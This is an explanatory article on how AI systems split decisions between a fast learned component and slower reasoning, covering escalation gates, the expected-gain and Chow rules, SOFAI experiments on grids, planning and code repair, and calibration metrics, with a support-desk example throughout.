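# Fast and slow decisions in AI: how far quick judgments can be trusted, and when to hand over to slower reasoning

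## What are the fast and slow parts of an AI system?

Many AI systems divide their decisions between a fast component and a slow one. The fast component is learned and answers in one step, without reasoning or search. The slow component reasons, searches, checks or consults before it answers, and it may be a model, an ordinary algorithm or a person. Escalation means passing a case from the fast component to the slow one, and the escalation rate is the share of cases passed on. The gate is the rule or model that decides which cases to escalate. Engineers accept the added complexity because the fast component uses little compute and is often right. But it is also imprecise, and many of its mistakes come with no warning, so the system's accuracy depends heavily on the gate.

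The idea comes from psychology, and so do the names System 1 and System 2 that engineers often give to the two parts.

### Intuition and deliberation in people

Most adults can say at once what half of $100 is, but to multiply 220 by 30 they have to work step by step and hold the intermediate results in mind. Theories that explain human thinking by the interplay of these two modes are called dual-process theories. They grew partly out of a card puzzle devised by Peter Wason, in which people choose which two of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people pick the cards the rule mentions, whether or not logic requires them. According to the review *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, Wason and Jonathan Evans called this "matching bias" and attributed it to automatic processes outside awareness. Keith Stanovich and Richard West brought the labels System 1 and System 2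 into the study of reasoning around 2000, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous.

In a standard demonstration, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance (10 percent against 9), yet people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman share the usual account, which is that intuition supplies an answer by default and people deliberate only when needed. Nobody in the field holds that quick answers are always wrong or slow ones always right. Practice also makes slow skills fast. An 1899 study of telegraph operators described learners taking in the code letter by letter at first, and later in whole words and phrases.

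It is unclear whether the mind contains two systems. *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, a review of the terminology, reports a brain-imaging study in which quick and deliberate judgments of facial expressions activated the same networks. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* found only differences of degree between more and less reflective people, though its design was correlational and most of its conclusions about process came from exploratory analyses. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain the same data with a single operation, pattern completion.

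In AI, "fast" and "slow" describe the roles of a system's parts, so an engineer doesn't have to settle whether human thought divides into two systems. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* presents an architecture called SOFAI, with a fast solver, a slow solver and a gate between them, and says explicitly that it does not try to copy the brain's physiology. In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy, thinks that human thought lies on a spectrum but sees nothing wrong with building a machine out of two separate parts.

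### What fills the two roles

The simplest fast component is a neural network that runs once. The input enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer outputs the result. This is called a forward pass. The computation it requires depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one of the same length.

A language model runs one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If the answer is a single label, one pass may be enough. In thinking mode, the model first writes out its reasoning, perhaps thousands of tokens, and each new pass takes in the tokens already produced. The same network can therefore serve as either the fast or the slow part of a system, depending on how many passes it runs.

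Game programs divide the work differently. In AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Playing the most probable move without searching would be a fast decision. The full program instead uses those probabilities to guide a search through many possible continuations, then picks its move based on the results. Other systems pair a small, fast language model with a larger, slower one, or a fast model with a slower human expert.

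Whether a component of an AI system counts as fast or slow depends on what it is compared with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) classes language models as System 2 machines because they generate text token by token. It contrasts them with decision models, which return probabilities over preset options in one pass and write no text. But in SOFAI's version for planning problems, a language model is the fast part and a conventional planning algorithm is the slow one.

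### A support desk as an example

Roitman thinks fast models suit decisions such as rating the urgency of a support ticket from 1 to 5. A software company that receives thousands of tickets a day could use a small classifier to score each one's urgency and assign it to a queue for billing, account access, technical faults or security. A language model in thinking mode, which can look up the customer's history, would back up the classifier, and support staff would back up the model. Roitman puts the response time of specialised fast models at 10 to 70 milliseconds and that of language models at half a second to five seconds. The guide cites no measurements for these figures and warns that the gap varies with model size and hardware, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

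The classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each queue, which can be any number. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(i) = e^z(i) / [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n)]

Here z(i) is the score of option i and n is the number of options. Suppose a ticket scores 3 for billing, 1.5 for account access, 0.5 for technical faults and −1 for security. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.76, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.01. The simplest gate compares the highest probability with a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 0.70, the ticket goes straight to billing, but with a threshold of 0.90, it goes to the slow component.

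The 0.76 comes from a formula, and only a comparison with past tickets can show whether billing is the correct queue 76 percent of the time at that score. The probabilities for the four queues also add up to one, so one queue still comes out highest even when the ticket belongs in none of them.

Three tickets show the range of cases the gate has to handle. One customer writes that the company charged her twice in March, which is plainly a billing matter. Another cannot log in and has found a payment he never made. His words fit both billing and account access, but someone has most likely taken over his account, so the ticket should go to security. The last customer cheerfully thanks the company for a quick refund, then mentions that another firm's invoices have started to appear on his page. This is a data leak, though the ticket's wording makes it seem less urgent.

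### Before the answer or after it

A gate can sit in either of two places. A router chooses the component before any answer exists. It uses the ticket and whatever can be quickly computed from it, such as its length, its language, the type of customer, whether it contains the word "payment", and the classifier's past record on similar messages. A router adds little delay, and a ticket sent directly to the slow component skips the fast one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 with a router that chose between faster and slower models according to the query. The Behavioural Insights Team points out that a controller that processes every small request at length can waste more than it saves.

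A router decides without seeing the fast component's answer. In a cascade, the fast component answers first, and the gate then decides whether to keep that answer. The gate can use the answer, its probability and the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. It can also apply checks that need an answer, such as a rule that no ticket mentioning an unknown payment may leave with an urgency of 1. However, the fast component has to run on every ticket, and a customer whose ticket is escalated waits for both components in turn.

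A cascade has a clear advantage for the customer who is locked out. The classifier might give his ticket a probability of 0.45 for billing and 0.41 for account access, and almost any threshold would send it to the slow component. It might give the thank-you note a probability of 0.97 for the lowest urgency, and the same gate would accept the classifier's answer. Neither a router nor a cascade has the slow component's answer when it chooses. The probabilities can show that the classifier is uncertain, but whether the slow component would do any better on this ticket is still a guess.

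### The switching problem

That missing answer creates a puzzle about human thought, which the psychologist Wim De Neys (2023) describes in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*. If intuition runs by default and deliberation takes over when needed, something has to detect when it is needed. The traditional explanation is that System 2 monitors the output of System 1 and intervenes when the two conflict. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that first comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. To detect that conflict, System 2 would already have to have worked out the correct answer, so deliberation would have to run just to determine whether it was needed.

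De Neys rejects the usual repairs. One is that System 2 monitors in a low-effort mode. But if a little effort is enough to find the rival answer, the high-effort mode is unnecessary, and if it is not enough, the monitor has no rival answer to compare with the quick one. Adding a third system to do the comparing leaves much the same problem, since it too has to wait for System 2's result. Running both systems all the time would spend effort on every trivial question, and the quick answer would either have to wait for the slow one or be given unchecked. Another repair is to suppose that people never switch of their own accord. De Neys grants that this view is coherent, but it doesn't explain how some people reach the deliberate answer by themselves.

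His own solution puts the switch inside System 1. Through schooling and practice, he argues, many answers that once took deliberation have become intuitions too. The marble problem then sets off two quick impulses, one from the number of red marbles and one from the ratio, and the friction between them serves as the warning. De Neys offers a simple formula for it:

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

I1 and I2 are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1, and U is the resulting uncertainty. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give a U of 0.9, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.4. A single intuition of strength 0.8 gives 0.2, and a problem that prompts no intuition gives the maximum of 1. Deliberation begins when U passes a threshold and continues until U drops below it. Miroslav Sirota objects, in a commentary printed with De Neys's article, that the model largely leaves out motivation. People give up on problems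 they cannot solve, and they try harder in an exam than in a dull experiment, so Sirota wants the threshold to depend on the stakes and on how much effort thinking takes.

The support desk has the same problem. Running the reasoning model on every ticket to find out which ones need it would save nothing. Unlike De Neys's reasoner, though, the company can run both components on a few thousand old tickets, record where they disagreed, and train a gate to predict disagreement on new ones. The gate doesn't have to compute the slow answer, but its prediction is also a quick learned guess and can be wrong in the same ways as the classifier's.

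### Do people sense their own mistakes?

De Neys's solution requires System 1 to be able to produce the supposedly deliberate answer. Some evidence that it can comes from experiments in which people answer twice, first under time pressure or while memorising something, and then at leisure. People whose final answer is correct have often given it the first time. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites, constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a range of classic tasks only from 62 to 52 percent. De Neys concedes that no experiment can exclude every trace of deliberation. Stanovich and Maggie Toplak, in another commentary, like the model but complain that De Neys is attacking a straw man. They say that reasoning researchers had, two decades earlier, dropped the idea that some answers are beyond System 1's reach.

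The warning should show up even in people who get the answer wrong. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, tested this with 247 students at the University of Leuven. A typical problem described Jo, an engineering student who likes beer and loud music, drawn at random from a group of 995 women and 5 men. The description suggests a man, but a woman is far more likely given the numbers. Only 20 percent of answers to these conflict problems followed the numbers, compared with 95 percent when the description and the numbers agreed. The students rated their confidence after each problem, and it was about 10 points lower on the conflict problems. The drop was just as large when the researchers counted only wrong answers. A second experiment, with a different reasoning task, gave nearly the same result. Among adolescents, the drop was about 10 points at age 16 and only 4 at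 13.

This is good evidence that something registers the conflict, but weaker evidence that people can use it as a warning. An average drop in confidence of 10 points across a group can't be used to tell which of one person's answers are wrong. The 16-year-olds who got their first problem of this kind wrong still rated their confidence at 67 percent.

Researchers disagree about what people are sensing. Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023), in *Illusory intuitions*, argue that a superficial shortcut can produce the logical answer by luck, so getting that answer intuitively does not prove that intuition uses logic. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, tested this with arguments such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow. If people sensed logic, the conflict between a believable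 conclusion and a faulty argument should lower their confidence. But when judging invalid arguments, the 94 students in the first experiment were more confident when belief and logic conflicted (an average of 72 out of 100) than when they agreed (66). With valid arguments they showed the usual pattern and were less confident when there was a conflict (69) than when there was none (76).

The students' quick reactions suggest why. When they had seven seconds to judge arguments built from made-up words, they accepted 73 percent of the valid ones and 66 percent of the invalid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The faulty form felt right to most of them, perhaps because the conclusion repeats terms from the premises, much as Wason's subjects picked the cards that the rule had named. When the conclusion was also believable, both its form and its content inclined them to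 accept it, so there was no conflict for them to notice.

This result is less of a problem for De Neys's mechanism than for the hope that it will catch mistakes. His formula works with any two intuitions, correct or not, and the students' doubts did track the conflict between their impulses. But the warning measures disagreement inside the fast process, so a mistake on which all the quick impulses agree produces no warning. The thank-you note with the stray invoices is an example. Every cue the classifier has learned points to low urgency, the probability comes out at 0.97, and a gate that relies on that number will leave the data leak at the bottom of the pile.

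## When is slow reasoning worth its cost?

Whether a gate should escalate a case depends on four things: how likely the fast component is to be right, how likely the slow component is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and how much the extra reasoning would cost. A gate that uses only the first can spend money on cases where slower reasoning won't help.

### The expected-gain rule

Call the chance that the fast answer is right p, and the chance that the slow answer would be right q. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of thinking, including compute, staff time and the customer's wait. A company that keeps the fast answer can expect to lose (1 − p)L. If it escalates, it can expect to lose (1 − q)L through the slow component's own errors, and it pays c whatever happens. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

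(1 − q)L + c < (1 − p)L

which simplifies to

(q − p)L > c

Suppose the fast component has probability p = 0.90 of sending a support ticket to the right queue, the slow component has probability q = 0.97, and running the slow component costs c = 5 cents. If sending the ticket to the wrong queue costs $2, escalation saves an expected 0.07 × $2 = 14 cents in errors, which is more than the 5 cents it costs, so the ticket should go to the slow component. If the mistake costs only 50 cents, the expected saving falls to 3.5 cents and the company should keep the fast answer. The two options break even at an error cost of c/(q − p), or about 71 cents.

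Another customer writes only "It still doesn't work", and here p and q are both 0.60. The classifier's confidence is much lower than it was for the first ticket, but (q − p)L is zero whatever an error costs, so escalating would waste 5 cents. If q were 0.55, escalating would also add errors. Low confidence is a reason to escalate only if the slow component is more likely to be right. Asking the customer what she was trying to do may be better value, and the company can use the same rule to decide whether the question is worth the delay.

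The rule gives every error the same cost, but some errors are much more expensive than others. The classifier gave the thank-you note with the stray invoices a score of 0.97 for the lowest urgency. If the other 0.03 is the chance of a data leak that would cost $500, keeping the fast answer has an expected cost of $15. A slow component that caught only half of such leaks would save $7.50 on average, for 5 cents. When errors are this unequal, the gate has to weight each possible error by its own cost. The rule also treats c as fixed, but c is higher if the situation gets worse during the delay. This can happen in *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), where a video game keeps running while the slow model thinks.

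### Chow's rule and fixed thresholds

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a fixed confidence threshold is the best policy. If a classifier receives a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a fixed penalty c for each refusal to answer, the best rule is to refuse whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less.

This is a special case of the expected-gain rule, which can also be written as: escalate when

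p < q − c/L

If q is the same for every case, the right-hand side is a constant, and the gate needs only the fast component's confidence. Setting q = 1 and L = 1 gives Chow's threshold, 1 − c. At the support desk, with q = 0.97 and c = 5 cents, the threshold is 0.945 when an error costs $2 and 0.87 when it costs 50 cents. The ticket with p = 0.90 should therefore go to slow reasoning in the first case but not in the second. Because the threshold depends on the cost of an error, an engineer can't choose a good one by studying the classifier alone.

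With two options and a penalty of 0.2 for refusing, Chow's classifier answers when the probability of the first option is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and refuses in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability often doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the true probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. Both points are correct. An error in the probability does harm only when it moves a case across a threshold, but a classifier that reports 0.97 for tickets it gets right 80 percent of the time will make many such errors.

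### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea a more general form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do. Their agent has some beliefs b and a set of possible actions, and it can act at once or first perform a computation k that may change its beliefs to b′. For a single computation, the value is

V(k) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(k)

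Here U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, each maximum ranges over the available actions, and E averages over the results the computation might have. The full definition also counts what later computations could add. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

A computation that cannot change the action is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado, where both evacuations and damage to unevacuated cities have a cost. Another simulation of the storm has value for a city only if some possible result would reverse the decision there. Similarly, if billing and account access tickets go to the same team, there is no value in reasoning further about a ticket that is equally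 likely to belong in either queue.

Russell and Wefald's agent can weigh a new result against what it already believed, so on average further thinking uses computation but doesn't make its decisions worse. A cascade usually discards the fast answer once it has a slow one, so it loses accuracy wherever q is lower than p.

Estimating V(k) also takes computation. To value a step of thought exactly, an agent would have to simulate its own later thinking many steps ahead. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this as probably infeasible and instead assumes that the next step of thought will be the last, estimating only the improvement from that step. This estimate, which researchers call myopic, undervalues computations that help only in combination with others, such as the first half of a proof.

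*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because the agent reaches the same solution at a higher total cost. A limited amount of metareasoning can still do better than either. At the support desk, escalating the ticket in the $2 example brings a net gain of 9 cents. If one ticket in ten is like that and the rest gain nothing, even a perfect gate saves an average of only 0.9 cents per ticket compared with never escalating, so a gate that costs a cent per ticket to run would lose money.

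Engineers still design systems this way. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the definition to language models, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate software through its graphical interface. For those agents, "thinking" includes fetching evidence and checking results. Some of these steps require acting in the outside world, which takes time and may change something.

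### When the fast model's confidence is enough

In most cascades, the gate uses only the fast model's confidence and has no information about q. These gates often work well, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They look for the gate that minimizes the cascade's errors while escalating at most a given share of cases. They show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty c for each escalation, and that the best gate escalates exactly when q − p exceeds c, which is the expected-gain rule with L = 1. A company that doesn't know what penalty to set can therefore choose the maximum share of cases to escalate, which determines c.

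Confidence alone is enough to rank cases for escalation if the cases with the lowest p also have the most to gain. Suppose three tickets have p of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. If the slow component's chances of getting them right (q) are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80, the gains are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.30, so a confidence gate escalates the tickets in the right order even though q varies. If q is only 0.50 on the last ticket, escalating it gains nothing, but a confidence gate that can escalate only one ticket would still choose it.

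Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure in three ways, all with image classifiers. In one experiment, the fast model had learned all the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the slow model specialised in dogs. It had trained on all the dog pictures (119 classes) but only 2 or 4 percent of the rest. The confidence gate escalated any picture on which the fast model had low confidence, including many that weren't of dogs, on which the slow model did worse. When the slow model had trained on everything, taking its confidence into account barely helped.

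Label noise caused a different kind of waste. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another dataset, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The fast model had low confidence on those images, so the gate kept sending them to the slow model, which was no more accurate. A support desk has the same problem if its staff have always filed a certain complaint under billing or technical faults more or less at random, because there is no rule for slower reasoning to find.

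The remaining experiment used a distribution shift. Some classes had 500 training images each and others only 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger model handled the classes with few training images better than the smaller one did, so most of the gain from escalation came from those classes, and the confidence gate missed part of that gain.

In each case, the researchers fixed this by training the gate on both models' results, as the support desk could do with its old tickets. They marked each held-out example +1 if only the slow model was right, −1 if only the fast model was right and 0 otherwise, then trained a small network to predict the mark from the fast model's output probabilities. Learned gates beat plain confidence in all three settings, most clearly with the dog specialist at low escalation rates. They helped little with two good general models, and if the gate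 can't predict the slow model's errors, it behaves much like plain confidence. A learned gate can also overfit. When the specialist had seen 8 percent of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one gate that did well on its training data failed on new pictures.

### SOFAI's arbiter

The learned gates reduce the whole calculation to one prediction. SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), which Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues developed at IBM and several universities, keeps the parts of the calculation separate. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021), an early paper on the architecture, describes the gate as a separate program called the "metacognitive agent". It uses a record of past problems, which solver handled each one, and the result.

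Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, give the full procedure for a version that crosses a grid one square at a time. For each move, it works as follows:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and reports its confidence.
2. The arbiter computes its trust in the move. This is the lower of two figures: the reported confidence, and the share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no rule.
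3. The arbiter accepts the move immediately if trust is above a preset level of risk aversion, between 0 and 1, and the score on the current route is not noticeably worse than the average at that square.
4. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's expected running time by the time remaining. If the result is more than 1, there is no time to think, and the arbiter accepts the fast move.
5. Once in a while it picks a solver at random, to keep gathering experience of both.
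6. In all other cases, it estimates how much more reward the slow solver would earn from this square than the fast move. It runs the slow solver if that gain is at least as large as the time ratio from step 4.

Step 6 is the expected-gain rule, with the estimated gain replacing (q − p)L and the time ratio replacing c. The same deliberation therefore needs a larger estimated gain to be worthwhile as the deadline approaches. The fast solver's running time doesn't enter the comparison, because the fast solver has already run by then. Steps 2 to 4 are a quick first check that lets the arbiter skip the full calculation, which is a practical way to reduce the time and computation that metareasoning itself takes.

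The arbiter also adjusts itself between routes. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, it pauses after every 25 routes and uses the slow solver to recompute the most recent fifth of the recorded routes, starting from the point where the fast solver made its first move. If the recomputed routes score better, the arbiter becomes more likely to call the slow solver.

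### Crossing a grid

The experiment used 10 randomly generated grids, each with 18 penalised squares and four penalised directions of movement. The program was not told what these were or where the goal was. It lost 50 points for each broken constraint and 4 for each move, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten could land on a square other than the intended one. The fast solver looked up past moves from the current square and chose the one with the best expected reward. The slow solver was a model of human choice that alternates between obeying the constraints and keeping the route short, adding to its preference for each move until one passes a threshold. Its estimates of how good each move was came from earlier reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) on the grid.

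The program made 500 trips across each grid. The averages were:

| | Score | Moves | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −622 | 21.6 | 26 |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 |
| Both, with arbiter | −156 | 16.3 | 100 |

The combination had the best score and took less than half as long as the slow solver, but its routes were longer. Its score improved to −122 when the fast solver made a quarter of its moves at random, with routes of 9.4 moves and a time of 70 milliseconds. A little randomness helps because a fast solver that always repeats its best-known move can get stuck in a loop.

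The balance between the solvers also changed with experience. The arbiter alternated between them in the early trips, but after about 150 trips it consistently used the fast one more. The researchers compare this to the way people learn to read or drive. The shift happens because every move goes into the shared record, so the fast solver can look up the slow solver's good moves. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, it could not benefit from the record, and the arbiter kept relying mainly on the slow one.

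Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased the slow solver's share of moves from 22 to 34 percent and cut the average number of broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94. The score improved from −201, hardly better than the slow solver's −208, to −122. The main comparison has the same −122, so its results apparently also come from a risk aversion of 1. But at that setting the quick check in step 3 never accepts a move, because trust can never exceed 1, and every decision goes on to the later steps.

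A further set of runs in the same article suggests the advantage is fragile. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues varied how far a route could fall behind the average before the arbiter considered the slow solver, switched the periodic self-adjustment on and off, and tried five versions of the fast solver on grids with three or four penalised directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the slow solver alone had a better average score. For example, with four penalised directions and a fast solver that was random a quarter of the time, one typical setting scored −211 in 28 milliseconds, against −158 in 101 milliseconds for the slow solver. The article doesn't explain the reversal. These runs support the more modest claim that the arbiter saves a good deal of time but loses some quality. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on L and c.

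### Planning problems

A planning program has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. *Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) gave SOFAI up to 60 seconds to solve each of 700 problems in Blocks World, where a mechanical arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The slow solver was Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches through possible actions. The fast solvers were Plansformer, a small language model fine-tuned on planning problems, and a lookup that reused the plan from the most similar past problem.

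This arbiter multiplies the fast solver's confidence by the average share of goals that its past plans achieved, and by default it tries the plan if the product is at least 0.6. With a confidence of 0.8, a plan passes if the past average is 0.9 (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) but fails if it is 0.7 (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). Until the fast solver has 20 past plans, the arbiter sets the average to 1 so that the solver can build up experience. If the plan fails this first check, the arbiter compares it with a slow plan that is assumed to achieve every goal. This is equivalent to setting Chow's q to 1, except that the slow planner might run out of time.

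Fast Downward alone solved 586 of the 700 problems, and the best combination solved 671, but the average time rose from 12.3 to 18.5 seconds. A problem counted as solved if the plan achieved at least half of the goals. This low threshold matters even more in a second set of 240 problems, about what several agents know of a coin in a box. The slow planner alone solved 149 of these, and SOFAI with the similarity lookup solved 222 in about a third of the time. But a version that pulled old plans from memory at random solved 181. Some of the improvement therefore came from accepting incomplete plans, and a random old plan was sometimes good enough. Fabiano and colleagues argue that half a plan may be better than none when time runs out, but the slow planner was trying to produce a complete one.

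*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* applies a stricter standard by counting correct plans, on 100 problems from each of six domains. The language model Plansformer alone solved 71 percent of the problems, and the planner Fast Downward alone solved 76 percent. Together they solved 84 percent, and the average time fell from Fast Downward's 17.1 seconds to 8.7. Almost all of the benefit came from two domains where Fast Downward often ran out of time. In Blocks World, one of the two, the success rate rose from 51 to 83 percent. On the easy domains, Fast Downward needed about a tenth of a second, and waiting for Plansformer first added about two seconds to every problem.

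A different "slow" planner, LPG, was faster than Plansformer, the "fast" one. LPG solved every problem in an average of 0.66 seconds, while Plansformer needed 2.2. Adding Plansformer to LPG therefore couldn't raise the success rate, and it nearly quadrupled the time. However, 76 percent of the combination's plans were as short as possible, compared with 46 percent of LPG's. Shorter plans might justify the extra time in a factory that will repeat the plan a thousand times.

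Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, also found that the benefit of adding a fast component depends on how long the slow one takes, in this case for simulated robots steering around obstacles. The fast component was a neural network that reached the goal without a collision in only 36 percent of cases. The gate simulated the network's proposed path and accepted it only if it was free of collisions and ended at the goal. With a slow planner that averaged 5.7 seconds on its own, the combination cut the average time to 5.0 seconds and left the success rate at about 85 percent. With a quicker planner, it raised the success rate from 82 to 84 percent but also raised the average time from 0.66 to 0.98 seconds. With the slower planner, the time fell from 3.4 to 1.5 seconds on open ground with a few large obstacles, but fell little or not at all in mazes and long slaloms,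 where the network nearly always failed. The accepted paths also tended to be longer or to pass closer to obstacles.

Yan and colleagues considered using the network's confidence score to choose which rejected paths the slow planner should start from, but judged it too unreliable a guide to whether a path was feasible. They used a collision check to decide when to hand over to the slow planner.

### A language model with a checker

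The language-model version of SOFAI relies even more on checking. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) paired a small language model that answered without reasoning first (IBM's Granite 3.3, with 8 billion parameters) with a reasoning model of the same size (DeepSeek R1 8B). They tested the pair on graph colouring, which means assigning a limited number of colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points match, and on repairing short programs that each contained a single bug.

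A program checks each answer exactly. For a colouring, it counts the connected pairs that have different colours, and for repaired code, it runs a set of tests. If there are errors, the fast model receives a list of them and tries again, up to 15 times. The arbiter calls the reasoning model only when the fast model runs out of attempts or stops improving.

On colouring problems with solvable networks of 25 points, this system solved 42 percent and the reasoning model alone solved 2 percent. In program repair, it fixed 70 percent of the Python programs and 73 percent of the C++ programs, while the reasoning model alone fixed 37 and 40 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues report that the system also took less time on both tasks. Showing the reasoning model the fast model's failed attempts helped with program repair but hurt with colouring. The researchers suggest that a bug needs only a local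 fix, whereas a bad colouring may have to be redone from the beginning, so the old attempt is a distraction.

The comparison favours the combination, because its fast model could make many attempts with exact feedback while the reasoning model worked alone without feedback. The result is good evidence for checking and retrying, but much weaker evidence about when to switch models, since a reasoning model with the same checker might have improved too. The models were also small even by the standards of 2025, and an ordinary search program can colour a network of 25 points almost instantly.

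### From grids to support tickets

In the more convincing SOFAI results, the gate could test the fast answer before accepting it, by executing the plan, simulating the path or running the program. The fast component then doesn't need to predict its own errors well, as the robot network with its 36 percent success rate shows. The case for a cascade is strong when the test is exact and takes little time or compute, and the slow component takes a lot.

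The grid is the exception, since no test can certify a single move in advance. Its arbiter uses confidence, past results and an estimated gain, which is closer to what a gate at a support desk has to do. But the program crossed each grid 500 times and could look up what had happened on the same square before. A support desk doesn't receive the same ticket 500 times, and no test can prove that a message belongs in billing, so its gate has to estimate p and q from old tickets that only resemble the new one.

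It is also unclear how much the arbiter's design contributes, because the SOFAI experiments compare the combined system with each solver working alone, but don't compare the arbiter with a plain confidence threshold or random escalation at the same escalation rate. Bailo compares confidence-based escalation with random escalation for a decision model that passes harder choices to a reasoning model, and finds that the advantage over random escalation depends on how well the decision model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

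## How is the imprecision of a fast component measured?

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. People often confuse it with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. A component can have either without the other, and neither follows from its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Stability also matters. A test that asks each question only once won't show that a component changes its answer when a customer words the same complaint differently.

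### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each sort 1,000 old support tickets and get 800 right. A's confidence is 0.80 on every ticket. B's confidence is 0.95 on 750 tickets, of which it gets 735 right, and 0.70 on the other 250, of which it gets 65 right.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

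ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here Σ sums over all bins b, n(b) is the number of cases in a bin, N is the total number of cases, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. B is right on 98 percent of the tickets where it reports 95 percent confidence, and on 26 percent of those where it reports 70 percent. Its ECE is 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.44, or about 0.13.

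A looks perfect on this measure, but its confidence gives no hint of which 200 tickets it got wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. For A every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B's 800 right and 200 wrong answers make 160,000 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 135,975 of them and the two are level in 23,050, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Only the order of the scores counts, so AUROC also works for scores that are not on a probability scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose it for that reason.

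The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and B scores 0.112 against A's 0.160. Roitman gives a formula that splits the score into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes, minus a credit for separating the cases. The uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. A has no penalty or credit, while B has a penalty of 0.049 and a credit of 0.097. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability, but it can bring its ECE to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as A does.

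The risk–coverage curve shows most directly what a gate could do with these numbers. For a threshold t, let K(t) be the number of cases with a confidence of at least t, and W(t) the number of those that are wrong. Then

coverage(t) = K(t) / N  and  risk(t) = W(t) / K(t)

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is useful, also lowers risk. B's risk falls from 20 percent at full coverage to 2 percent at 75 percent coverage (15 errors in 750 tickets). A's risk stays at 20 percent however few tickets it keeps.

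| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.112 |
| Risk at 75% coverage | 20% | 2% |
| Accuracy after escalating 250 tickets | 82.5% | 96% |

### What a gate needs

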